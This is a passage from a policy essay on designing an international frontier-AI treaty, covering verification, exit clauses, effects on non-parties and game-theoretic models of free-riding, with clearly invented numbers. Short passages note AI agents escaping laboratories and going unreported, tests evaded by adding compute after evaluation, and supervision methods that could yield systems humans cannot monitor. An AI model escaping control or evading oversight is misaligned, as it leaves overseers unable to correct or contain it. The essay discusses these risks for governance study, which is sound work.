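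Such a processor could either report banned work or block it. If it only reports, a state that abandons the agreement can switch all its chips to banned work at once. If it blocks, a state that finds a way around it gains a larger head start, because its rivals' chips still obey the rules. Older chips without the processor would need separate monitoring. More efficient training would also let sites too small to trigger inspection do work that once took a large data centre.

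Gan's model leaves out the security risk of inspections. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how to attack it. If that risk doubled the effective cost of monitoring, cooperation in Gan's main example would never start.

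**Tests of models** can be checked if independent testers have access to the model and can repeat them. But developers can add abilities after the test by letting a model reason for longer, try many answers or use other software. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more computing power on each answer. As computing power grows, B could pass a test honestly and then run the model with far more computing power than the testers used. Testers would have to repeat their tests with more computing power.

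Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen are based on existing commercial technology, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Incident reports are probably the hardest to check, because a laboratory can keep quiet about an agent's escape unless the agent breaks into another organisation and the victim reports it. As computing power grows, laboratories will run more agents, so the number of reports could stay steady even if laboratories report a smaller share of incidents. After escaping, more efficient models could also run on ordinary computers, where fewer people would notice them.

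The promise Washington finds easiest to make, to disclose accidents, is therefore hard to verify. That difficulty matters less than it would for a limit on training, because a state gains far less by hiding an accident than by hiding a training run.

### Withdrawal and notice periods

A government may accept a binding promise more readily if it knows how to get out of it. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

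| Treaty | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No reason needed after a minimum term, two years' notice | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | "Extraordinary events" that endanger supreme interests | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | No party has left |
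| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | A new agreement replaced it after the Soviet collapse |
| New START (2010) | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired |

An exit clause doesn't prevent disputes about whether an exit is valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many parties still don't recognise the second withdrawal.

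For an AI treaty that limits the computing power used in training, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before withdrawal. He imagines a non-party obtaining enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, the parties could still be waiting to resume training when the new data centre began operating. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The period would have to be shorter if construction became faster, but reliable monitoring of non-parties' chips might allow a longer one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if every state capable of frontier AI had joined.

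His clause deals with a non-party that builds openly, but secret cheating by a party needs a faster response. In Gan's main example, if A had to wait four months before restarting, it would need a catch-up time of almost 11 months, and cooperation would fail within the first six months. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but it also normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. An AI treaty would do better to state that a confirmed secret training run immediately releases the other parties from their own limits.

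### Terms for loosening the limits

Governments may also refuse a limit because they fear it will outlast the danger. Finke suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

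The simpler alternatives all have drawbacks. If the limits expired on a fixed date, developers could spend the last year preparing to develop AI rapidly once they ended. If the limits ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments could disagree with its verdict and resent having to follow it.

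National schedules would let these terms differ between promises. A state's promise to warn others about escaped systems could continue indefinitely, while its limit on training could come up for review every year.

### What one exit does to the other bargains

In the earlier example of a combined treaty, A promised warnings, B promised tests of its models, and C promised records of its exports of chip-making machines. If A withdrew, the rest could come apart step by step:

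1. B agreed to test for biological-weapon risks in return for A's warnings. Once the warnings stop, B wants to end those tests.
2. C agreed to send quarterly export records in return for warnings within 24 hours. It now has no reason to continue.
3. B agreed to test for hacking ability at C's request mainly because the combined treaty would bring it A's faster warnings and C's quarterly records. Without them, B wants to end the hacking tests too.

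Little would be left of the agreement between B and C, even if they had never quarrelled. C's exit would do less damage. A might go back to giving warnings within 72 hours and B might drop the hacking tests, but their original exchange of warnings for biological-weapon tests would still make sense.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one state's notice ended the treaty for everyone. The narrower rule in Article XXVII of the GATT lets a member withdraw a concession it initially negotiated with a government that has since left, provided it notifies the other members and, if asked, consults those with a substantial interest. An AI treaty could copy this by recording which state bargained for each promise. If A left, B could drop the biological-weapon tests and C could stop the quarterly records that A had bargained for, but B would still owe C the hacking tests.

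If state A left an agreement, state B might think it unfair that only B was still bound, and give notice too, especially if A had left to train larger models. To slow further exits, the parties could agree in advance that safety tests continue for a fixed period after any state leaves, while the remaining states renegotiate. B would probably accept only a short period, because its laboratories would be waiting for test results while A's were not.

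## What reaches non-parties without any clause

State D is safer while B tests its models, although nobody promised D anything. But if strict rules in A and B drive researchers to a country that has none, D may end up in more danger than before the treaty.

### Two tests for each effect

For any effect on outsiders, negotiators can ask whether the parties can withhold it and whether one state's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses these tests to sort goods into four kinds. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and each barrel can be used only once. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can exclude outsiders but members don't use it up. Ocean fish are a common good, open to everyone but exhaustible. A stable climate is a public good, which nobody can withhold or use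 up.

Applied to an AI agreement, the tests give roughly these answers:

| Effect on non-parties | Can parties withhold it? | Does one state's use leave less for others? | Closest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower catastrophic risk | No | No | Public |
| Published safety research | Only before publication | No | Public |
| Safer exported products | Partly, if companies sell a different version abroad | No, as far as the safer design is concerned | Between public and club |
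| Incident warnings | Yes, until the news gets out | No | Club |
| Model access | Yes, if the weights stay on the company's servers | A little, because every answer uses computing power | Club |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private |

Some benefits that only parties receive can quickly become available to non-parties. A warning stops being a club good when a newspaper prints it, and a model stops being one when its developer publishes the weights.

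Blomquist and colleagues regard the knowledge that safety research produces as largely a public good. The computing power, money and specialists needed to produce it are private goods. A laboratory therefore pays the full cost of its safety work while much of the benefit goes to others, so companies and governments tend to do too little of it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes the same argument about collecting training data for safer models, which each developer would like somebody else to do. A company has less reason to leave safety work to others if customers prefer safer products, because it then earns back some of the cost.

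A powerful state may still find it worthwhile to provide safety on its own. Blomquist and colleagues note that it could set and enforce standards mainly for its own benefit, and other countries would gain as well.

### How restraint lowers risk elsewhere

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and is geographically widespread. Harm on that scale would also reach states outside the treaty. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that criminals anywhere could use a model that designs dangerous chemicals or writes malicious software. People can also use AI products from abroad, so D can't fully protect itself by regulating its own companies.

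The numbers here are invented, because no treaty on frontier AI exists whose effect anyone could measure. Suppose A, B and E each have one laboratory, and each laboratory has an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 11.5%. If A and B sign a treaty and cut their own risks to 1%, that chance falls to about 5.9%. D and E get the same reduction without signing.

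Most of the remaining risk comes from E. However careful A and B become, they can't bring the total risk below 4% unless E changes too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, goes further, arguing that a single reckless project outside the treaty could cancel out the benefit of every party's caution.

### Safety research that rivals say they can share

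In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Contributors to the resulting consensus included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They identified several subjects on which competitors lose little by working together, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety:

- thresholds for deciding when a model is too dangerous
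- better tests for dangerous abilities
- filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child abuse material from training data
- safeguards for open-weight models
- hardware that can prove what a chip has been doing
- shared systems for reporting incidents

Data filters are perhaps the easiest of these to share, because no developer gains from having bioweapon protocols in its training data. The participants cited an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. This made the model over ten times more resistant to later retraining with that knowledge than models with safeguards added after training. If a laboratory in A publishes such a filter, one in E can copy it the same day.

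E's laboratory can also ignore a published method. The participants concluded that developers could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents with methods that already existed. Publication gives outsiders the method, but they still need a reason to use it and people who know how. The consensus also doesn't bind any government, and the contributors did not all agree on how to rank the research.

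Some safety research makes AI more capable as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. The method can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a crime, but it also makes the model a better assistant and therefore a better product. The Singapore participants similarly worried that a company with a good method for using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones might go on to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor.

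Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state that shares, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage a joint tool. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. For example, a common definition of an AI incident mostly records what both sides already know, while a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may draw on secret knowledge of such weapons.

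These are expert judgments rather than measurements, and they do not fit easily with the Singapore list, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. Governments could probably share the procedure for running such a test and keep its most sensitive questions secret. The same approach might work for the test methods that the United States and China have discussed sharing.

In the early 1960s the United States shared safety technology with its Cold War rival, giving the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

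Researchers already share a lot across borders without a treaty. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But most American AI safety work has no foreign co-author, so researchers elsewhere learn from it mainly by reading what the Americans publish.

### The Brussels effect

A company that sells in many countries may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because separate versions would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because the European Union often sets strict rules for a market that few companies want to leave. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) accepts that companies often comply early, even where European rules have no legal force, but argues that this doesn't make the rules legitimate, since the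 companies may only be managing costs.

According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), companies outside the EU must comply with the EU's AI Act if the output of their AI systems affects people inside the EU. A software company in D that sells to French hospitals must therefore comply. This legal duty is separate from the Brussels effect, which begins when the company also sells the compliant version to D's hospitals, although no law requires it to.

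*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites researchers who suggest that the size of the EU market may make the AI Act a global standard in practice. The act is not yet fully enforced, so it is too early to know how companies will respond.

The best measurement comes from web privacy. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports on visits to 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries, counting connections to trackers, which record people's activity for advertisers and others. If European privacy law had a strong Brussels effect, visitors from Germany and Australia would be tracked about equally.

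The sites that Yu and colleagues studied made 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average for visitors from the two EU countries in the sample, Germany and Spain, than for visitors from the other eight. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect in this, but conclude that European law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people inside the EU. The 28% may overstate the effect of EU law, because five of the eight other countries also require websites to ask for consent before tracking, and some of the banners may be there because of local law. However, earlier research that Yu and colleagues review found that sites aimed at audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to web technology providers after the EU's main privacy law took effect.

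AI might follow a different pattern, because the cost of a second version depends on what the rule covers. If B requires its laboratories to filter their training data, a laboratory would have to repeat an expensive training run to offer D an unfiltered model, so D would probably get the filtered one. But if B only requires a warning label or a block on certain questions, the laboratory can switch these off for users in D, since a website can detect a visitor's country and adjust what it does.

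A rule about release dates could even make D worse off. If B banned the sale of untested models only within its own borders, its companies could launch them in D first and use D's customers as testers. B's schedule in the earlier example avoids this because it bans the release of untested frontier models everywhere.

Companies can also arrange their work to escape a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a developer might process copyrighted works outside the EU to limit how far the AI Act applies, and still sell the resulting model in Europe. It gives no data on how often companies do this.

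### Researchers and computing that move abroad

A company could go further and move its laboratory. The MIRI team argues that even a few departures could matter, because only a small number of people can advance frontier AI. In the invented example, if researchers leave A and B for E, and the yearly risk from E's laboratory doubles to 8%, the total risk to D rises from 5.9% to 9.8%. That increase cancels about 70% of the risk reduction the treaty had achieved.

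The argument is plausible, but the MIRI team offers no data on how many would leave. The small share of India's graduates who stay in India suggests that AI researchers move in large numbers for better jobs, but it is less clear how many would move to escape a treaty. A treaty that required a few weeks of testing before each release would give them little reason to leave, whereas a halt would end many careers in frontier research.

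Under the MIRI team's proposal, parties would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Parties would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to states that ignored the ban, and would pay former AI developers to work on safer research, so that a state outside the agreement would have to offer more to attract them. The payments seem much easier to defend than the restrictions, which would apply to scientists abroad even if they had done nothing dangerous.

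A laboratory in A could rent machines in E and train a model over the internet without relocating its staff. The MIRI team fears that governments might do the same, publicly accepting a limit while secretly moving the banned work to an unmonitored country. Chip controls would reduce the danger by leaving E with fewer machines to rent out.

E may welcome all of this because it gains jobs, investment and expertise. D, which has no laboratory, gets little besides a share of the extra risk.

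### Outsiders that catch up

Even if nobody moves, E's own researchers can keep working while A and B wait. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of this decline close to the one Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, E could match A's best model in about four years with 1% of the computing A used.

But that rate comes from a period when the leading laboratories were working at full speed. If A and B stopped research on more efficient training, E would have fewer new ideas to copy, and in Gan's model copied ideas account for most of a follower's progress. The MIRI team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to overcome the parties' advantage in computing. It gives no estimate to support this, and it has a reason to expect outsiders to be slow because it advocates a halt.

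Open-weight models narrow the gap for non-parties. The Singapore participants put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability tested. E can download one and build on it, and would keep it even if A and B later agreed to stop publishing weights.

D could benefit if a successful laboratory in E sold it cheaper or better services than A's companies are allowed to offer, though those services might not have been tested for safety.

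### Rules that small companies can't afford

*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) examines how European AI rules could affect a small economy. Guatemalan companies that want to keep selling to the EU would have to comply, which may take substantial investment in technology and staff. Once they had paid for this, they would probably lobby their government to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home. Guatemala could end up with a law that was designed for a much richer market and that it had little part in shaping.

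The paper also gives no data for this argument, neither for the costs nor for the lost exports. Still, small companies would suffer most, because the same costs would take a larger share of their revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $200,000 a year, a company with sales of $100 million would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of $1 million would spend 20% and would probably give up the foreign market.

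The same safety rule could therefore protect patients in D and shut out D's software companies. Blomquist and colleagues warn more generally that safety requirements could hold back development and prolong old inequalities between countries. A treaty could reduce this burden by accepting tests done in other countries and encouraging governments to share testing software, as Britain has done with Inspect and Singapore with Moonshot.

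### Where negotiators have a choice

A and B can't keep the benefits of their restraint from D. They control exported products only indirectly, through how they write their rules for companies. They have the most control over chips and access to models on company servers, because they can supply one state, refuse another and change their minds later.

A will rarely want to withhold incident warnings from D, though it easily could, so it mainly has to decide how much detail to share. For example, it could tell D at once which systems to disconnect and give a full account of how the escape happened only to other parties.

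Once a government publishes research, it can no longer choose who has access to it. A joint research project could publish its safety findings for everyone and license its commercially valuable inventions to members. A training-data filter clearly belongs with the published findings. A method that makes models both safer and more capable could be published or licensed, and a cautious government might share it with a few trusted laboratories first, since it can still publish later.

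## Whether benefits for non-parties weaken the reason to join

State D has no AI laboratories to restrain, so A and B lose little by sharing warnings and test reports with it. State E could build frontier models. If E receives everything the parties give each other, and is already safer because they test their models, it has little reason to accept tests of its own models. The American complaint about free riders at the WTO rests on the same reasoning. Economists have studied this problem for more than thirty years, mostly in pollution and trade.

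### Barrett's test of a stable agreement

Nobody can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty, so its members have to prefer keeping it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models such agreements. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used this test on price-fixing cartels, where each firm does best if the others keep prices high while it undercuts them.

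In models like Barrett's, members jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The following example is simpler than his models and uses invented numbers. Ten identical states can each exercise restraint in AI. A state that does so loses 3.5 but gives all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so no state does it. If all ten act, each loses 3.5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

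| States that join | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 52 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Only the agreement of four is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would each be paying 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain of 0.5. A fifth state would gain 1.5 by joining but gains 4 by staying out, so it stays out. An agreement of five is unstable for the same reason, since any member would gain more by leaving while the other four carried on.

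The ten states therefore gain 26 in total when they could have gained 65, and each of the six that do nothing gains eight times as much as each of the four that act.

Barrett was similarly pessimistic, concluding that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. In their review of this research, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report that only two or three countries typically join in early models. Under a common assumption about costs and benefits, at most four join, however many countries there are.

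Governments have nevertheless made much larger agreements that work, including the Montreal Protocol. These treaties either gave members extra benefits or changed the consequences of staying out.

### What a members-only benefit adds

Suppose the members also give each other a benefit worth 3, such as access to chips, at no cost to themselves. In an agreement of all ten, each state now gets 9.5. A state that left would save the cost of restraint but lose the chips and end up with 9, so it stays.

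The benefit has to be worth more than 2.5, because a state that leaves saves 3.5 but loses the 1 it gained from its own restraint. This threshold is the same for every agreement of more than four states, so any benefit above it would draw in the six outsiders one after another until all ten states had joined.

If the members share the chips with outsiders, the incentive to join disappears. A state then gets 12 by leaving the full agreement and 9.5 by staying, so membership falls back to four. The six outsiders are also worse off, because each gets 7 instead of the 9.5 it would have got if the threat of exclusion had brought everyone in.

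Members can share some benefits with outsiders without removing the reason to join, because only the gap between what members and outsiders receive affects that decision. If members receive benefits worth 5 and outsiders receive some of them, worth 2, the gap of 3 is still large enough to make joining worthwhile. Nordhaus's climate clubs create the same kind of gap with a tariff on imports from non-members.

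### Entry thresholds

A treaty can also require a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. With a threshold of eight in the example, each of the eight members gets 4.5. If one pulled out, the treaty would lapse and they would all get nothing, so none has a reason to leave. The other two states stay outside with 8 each. The total is 52, twice what the agreement of four achieved, without any members-only benefit. The members could share everything with the two outsiders, and all eight would still have reason to stay.

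That result depends on whether seven states would refuse to go ahead if one of the eight withdrew. Those seven could each gain 3.5 by continuing, but would get nothing if they kept their word and stopped. A state that expects them to continue will leave, because it would gain 7 by leaving rather than 4.5 by staying. The same incentive to leave then arises with seven, six and five members. It ends at four, because every state knows that the remaining three would lose by continuing.

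Governments can make their refusal to proceed without a holdout more believable. Each legislature could pass a testing law that takes effect only when the treaty does, so seven states would each have to return to their legislatures before they could proceed without the holdout. Flexibility makes the refusal less believable. The Information Technology Agreement let its participants go ahead if they fell slightly short of their 90% target, which was practical but gave a reluctant government some hope that the others would not wait for it.

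A threshold of ten would raise the total to 65 if every state joined. It would also let any one state delay the agreement until the other nine met its demands.

For AI, a count of states would be a poor threshold, because eight states with no frontier laboratories could ratify a treaty. The treaty could instead name the states that must join, or require that members together hold a certain share of the world's advanced computing power. If it named both the United States and China, few would doubt that the treaty would fail without them, since neither is likely to limit its laboratories if the other does not.

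### Unequal states

The states in the example are identical, so it is a poor guide to which states will join. Grabisch and colleagues model four countries with different economies. Pollution harms only three of them. Countries join or leave one at a time, and those with more to gain from moving are more likely to move next. The process always ends in an agreement between two of the three countries that pollution harms. By the model's payoffs, such a pair achieves about a third of the gain that all four could make together.

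They then add a penalty for leaving, such as a damaged reputation. Once this penalty reaches 1.424, no country wants to leave an agreement that includes all four. The unharmed country loses that much by taking part, since its payoff falls from 4.5 to about 3.08. But the sequences that lead to full membership have a combined probability of only about 19%. In the rest, the agreement still stops at two members, because a penalty for leaving gives outsiders no reason to join.

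All the successful sequences start with the unharmed country, which never gains by joining an agreement that harmed countries have already begun. In its own view, the American government of 2026 resembles that country, since Trump calls AI "almost completely good". On this reasoning, the safety benefits of an agreement among other states would not be enough to attract the United States, and heavy penalties for withdrawal would not help.

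Differences between states can also produce agreements that are large but achieve little. In a 2013 study that Grabisch and colleagues review, large agreements were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. Similarly, a hundred states could sign an AI treaty, but nearly all of them might have no frontier laboratories to restrain.

### Side payments and repeated dealings

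The states in the example can't pay one another to join. In the four-country case, full cooperation is worth about 27.8 in total, compared with 25.1 under an agreement of two. The difference is more than enough to compensate the unharmed country. Grabisch and colleagues propose a way of sharing the total that gives the unharmed country 4.5, the same as it would have alone, and gives the other three more than they would have alone.

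The Montreal Protocol's fund shows that governments sometimes pay others to take part. An AI agreement might offer the state that is behind chips, money or an unusually strict inspection regime. Paying states to stop frontier projects would be riskier, because a government without one might start one to be paid to end it.

When states deal with each other repeatedly, members of an agreement can punish a state that leaves, which should make free-riding less attractive. But the obvious punishment is to stop their own restraint, which also harms them, so after a while they would rather forgive the offender and resume cooperating. In one of his two models, Barrett assumes repeated dealings and counts only punishments that the states would not prefer to renegotiate. Agreements in that model still achieve little when many countries take part.

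Some later models give more reason for hope. Grabisch and colleagues describe one from 2021 in which an effective agreement can emerge when countries can't make long-term commitments but can discuss what would happen if they reopened negotiations.

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from different assumptions about what a government expects to happen after it leaves. Few states will join if each expects the other members to carry on as before, as in the example, but all may stay if each expects the whole agreement to collapse. Real governments probably expect something in between, and their expectations may be wrong.

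The example also assumes that outsiders fail to contribute but don't undo what the members have done. In AI, a laboratory in E could cause the disaster that the members had worked to prevent.

### Evidence from tariff negotiations

The best data on free-riding come from trade, where a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause requires governments to extend a tariff cut to countries that gave nothing in return. In *Do countries free ride on MFN?* (2009), Ludema and Mayda tested how much this matters.

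They could not observe which countries had bargained over each product, so they worked out which ones had reason to. Suppose one exporter supplies 40% of a country's imports of shoes and another supplies 10%. The larger exporter gains four times as much from any given tariff cut. Its presence in the talks also makes about four times as much difference to the size of the cut, so it should be willing to give up roughly sixteen times as much for a deal. Small exporters would rather stay out of the talks and wait for the lower tariff. This helps justify the GATT's principal-supplier rule, because bargaining with the largest exporters leaves the smallest share of the benefit to free riders.

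If this is right, tariffs should be lower on products that come from a few large exporters. Ludema and Mayda measured concentration by summing the squares of the exporters' market shares. This index is 1 for a single exporter and 0.1 for ten equal exporters. They compared it with average American tariffs across 75 American manufacturing industries, allowing for trade agreements and differences in domestic political pressure between industries. The index was for 1993, the last year of bargaining in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, and the tariffs were for the next few years.

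A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a tariff about 0.8 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the average tariff was 4.2%. Ludema and Mayda estimate that tariffs would have been a third lower without free-riding.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Political pressures specific to the United States might have affected both tariffs and concentration, so Ludema and Mayda also used the concentration of Canada's suppliers to predict the American index. The estimate was similar but much less precise. When they divided the data into 386 narrower industries, a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of only 0.3 to 0.4 points after they controlled for other influences.

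Ludema and Mayda's later paper, *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* (2013), covers more countries, with data from more than 30 WTO members. A country that buys a large share of the world's supply of a product has an incentive to set a high tariff, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. Negotiations should remove this incentive if the sellers' governments take part. Ludema and Mayda estimate that taking these costs into account in negotiations lowered average tariffs by 22–27%.

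In a draft of the same paper, Ludema and Mayda (2011) put the reduction at about 20%, which they calculated was 63–80% of what was possible without free-riding. The published estimate of the reduction is higher, so the share may also have changed. In both versions, free-riding appears to have limited what negotiators achieved but not to have prevented agreement.

Beshkar and Lee dispute part of this explanation in *How Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?* (2017). They found lower negotiated tariffs in sectors where importers had more power over prices, whereas Ludema and Mayda's theory predicts higher tariffs there unless the exporters are concentrated enough to bargain them away. Beshkar and Lee think the pattern fits theories in which governments want room to respond to political pressure at home. Their finding casts more doubt on Ludema and Mayda's mechanism than on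 the link between concentrated exporters and low tariffs.

Governments have also found ways to stop a concession from reaching free riders. A German–Swiss treaty of 1904 lowered the tariff on certain mountain cattle, but only if they were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed above 800 metres for at least a month each year. Few other countries could supply cattle that qualified. AI negotiators could evade an MFN clause in the same way, by defining a benefit so narrowly that only one state qualified for it.

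### Bargaining with and without MFN

These findings on free-riding may not be enough to support the American case for closed agreements, because MFN also prevents countries from making deals at each other's expense.

Suppose France imports steel from Brazil and India. If France lowers its tariff for Brazil alone, Brazilian mills take customers from Indian ones. India may respond with a special deal that harms some other country. The two countries making each deal ignore the harm to everyone else. Under a most-favored-nation (MFN) rule, France must give India the same tariff cut it gives Brazil, so it is much harder for two countries to make a deal that harms a third in this way.

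In *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021) built a model of countries bargaining over tariffs and estimated it from 1990 trade flows and the tariffs that came out of the Uruguay Round. They then simulated the same negotiations without the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. Instead of rising as it did with the actual round, world income fell slightly below its 1990 level. The cause was too much tariff-cutting of the wrong kind, which they called "inefficient over-liberalization" in an earlier version of the paper (2018).

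This is consistent with Ludema and Mayda. MFN can leave tariffs higher than they should be and still produce a better result than countries competing for special deals. However, the comparison comes from a simulation of one round, the Uruguay Round, and there is no way to observe how that round would have gone without MFN.

The bargaining records from Torquay also suggest that free-riding did not dominate the talks. In the published 2020 version of their study, Bagwell and colleagues report little sign of strategic behaviour by the governments. They also find that multilateral reciprocity was important to the GATT's success, since governments could balance a lopsided deal with one country against their deals with others.

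The free-rider problem in trade may have eased since then. Ludema and Mayda (2015) found in *Dragons, Giants, Elephants and Mice* that exporters became more concentrated on average between 1993 and 2012. The main reason was the growth of preferential trade agreements. Countries with these agreements no longer depend on the MFN tariff, so fewer exporters are left to free-ride on it.

For AI, the trade evidence is most useful on questions of access. If A promised B priority for scarce chips, every other state would wait longer, and C might seek priority from another supplier. A series of such deals could leave most states worse off, as in the simulation. Commitments to restraint don't have this problem, because making a laboratory in A safer does not make C less safe.

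A more serious limit is that Ludema and Mayda studied free-riding by countries that were already in the WTO or could use its rules. A country free-rode by not bargaining over one product, even if it bargained over others. Their results therefore apply more to a state that signs an AI agreement and then offers little than to one that refuses to sign. An exporter that skipped the talks on shoes also couldn't destroy the gains from other countries' tariff cuts.

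### When free-riding by small states matters

Frontier AI is much more concentrated than the ten-state example, with most leading laboratories in two countries and only a few chip suppliers.

Suppose, in a variation on the example, that restraint by A and by B each gives every state a benefit of 4, while restraint by each of the eight small states gives only 0.25. Every state still receives 10 if all ten take part, and 8 if the eight small states stay out. Losing either A or B would reduce each state's benefit by 4, twice the loss from all eight small states staying out.

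In climate research, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly argues that it would help to negotiate with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and that emissions would fall even if those talks produced two or three competing treaties. The advice about whom to invite applies well to AI, but the claim about competing treaties may not, because two blocs that each restrained their own members could still race against each other.

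A small state can still matter if it makes essential equipment, as the Netherlands does, or if laboratories might move there. Negotiators therefore need to consider what a state could build, supply or host.

The treaty's training limits also determine how many states' participation matters. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would start regulating a model at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations. Going by Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips could perform 10²¹ operations in less than a day, so almost any state with a good university could break a limit that low, but only a few could reach 10²⁵. As algorithms improve, governments will want lower limits, and states whose absence once made no difference will become possible free riders.

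Free-riding by harmless states can still cause political trouble. If A's taxpayers finance shared testing for the whole world, its legislators may ask why dozens of countries pay nothing. Charging them a modest fee would address that complaint, while excluding D from safety warnings would do little to address it and could endanger people.

### When one absent state defeats the agreement

A state that does not sign can cause the agreement to fail in two ways. One of its laboratories might cause a catastrophe whatever the members do. Much sooner than that, the members might see its progress and decide that waiting is too risky.

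The incentives change if success depends on everyone. Suppose each of the ten states gets a benefit of 10 when all of them exercise restraint, but none of them benefits if even one refuses. A state that left would lose its gain of 6.5 and get nothing in return, so full membership would be stable without any reward. The members could share their chips and models freely without giving anyone a reason to leave.

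Having no agreement would also be stable, because no state wants to give up 3.5 for restraint that another state will make worthless. Governments in this position, as in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model, need reassurance that the others will comply, and inspections help more than rewards.

The danger is a state that wants to get ahead of the others in AI. Suppose E thinks that racing ahead while the other nine hold back would be worth 12 to it. Joining is worth 6.5, so a members-only benefit would have to be worth more than 5.5 to make joining the better choice, and few are likely to be that valuable.

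Withholding chips can also make racing less attractive. If E expects much slower progress without imported chips, racing might be worth only 5, and joining would then be better even without a reward. This relies on computing power being excludable, and Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chip controls have less effect on a state that already has large stocks or can make its own chips, and China is the most important state that might be in that position.

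An agreement without the United States or China cannot effectively limit frontier AI, whatever its entry threshold or rewards. It could still produce common tests and a warning system, which the absent state might join later. But its members would be unwise to accept a long halt in the hope that the absent state would follow.

### Warnings for all, chips for members

A mixed design would send incident warnings to every state and reserve chips for parties. Suppose warnings are worth 1 to each of the ten states in the original example, chips are worth either 3 or 2, and states join if parties' benefits exceed non-parties' by more than 2.5. Because every state receives the warnings, the difference in benefits is the value of the chips, so states join when chips are worth 3 but not when they are worth 2.

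| What outsiders receive | If chips are worth 3 | If chips are worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gap of 4, all ten join | Gap of 3, all ten join |
| Warnings | Gap of 3, all ten join | Gap of 2, only four stay |
| Warnings and chips | No gap, only four stay | No gap, only four stay |

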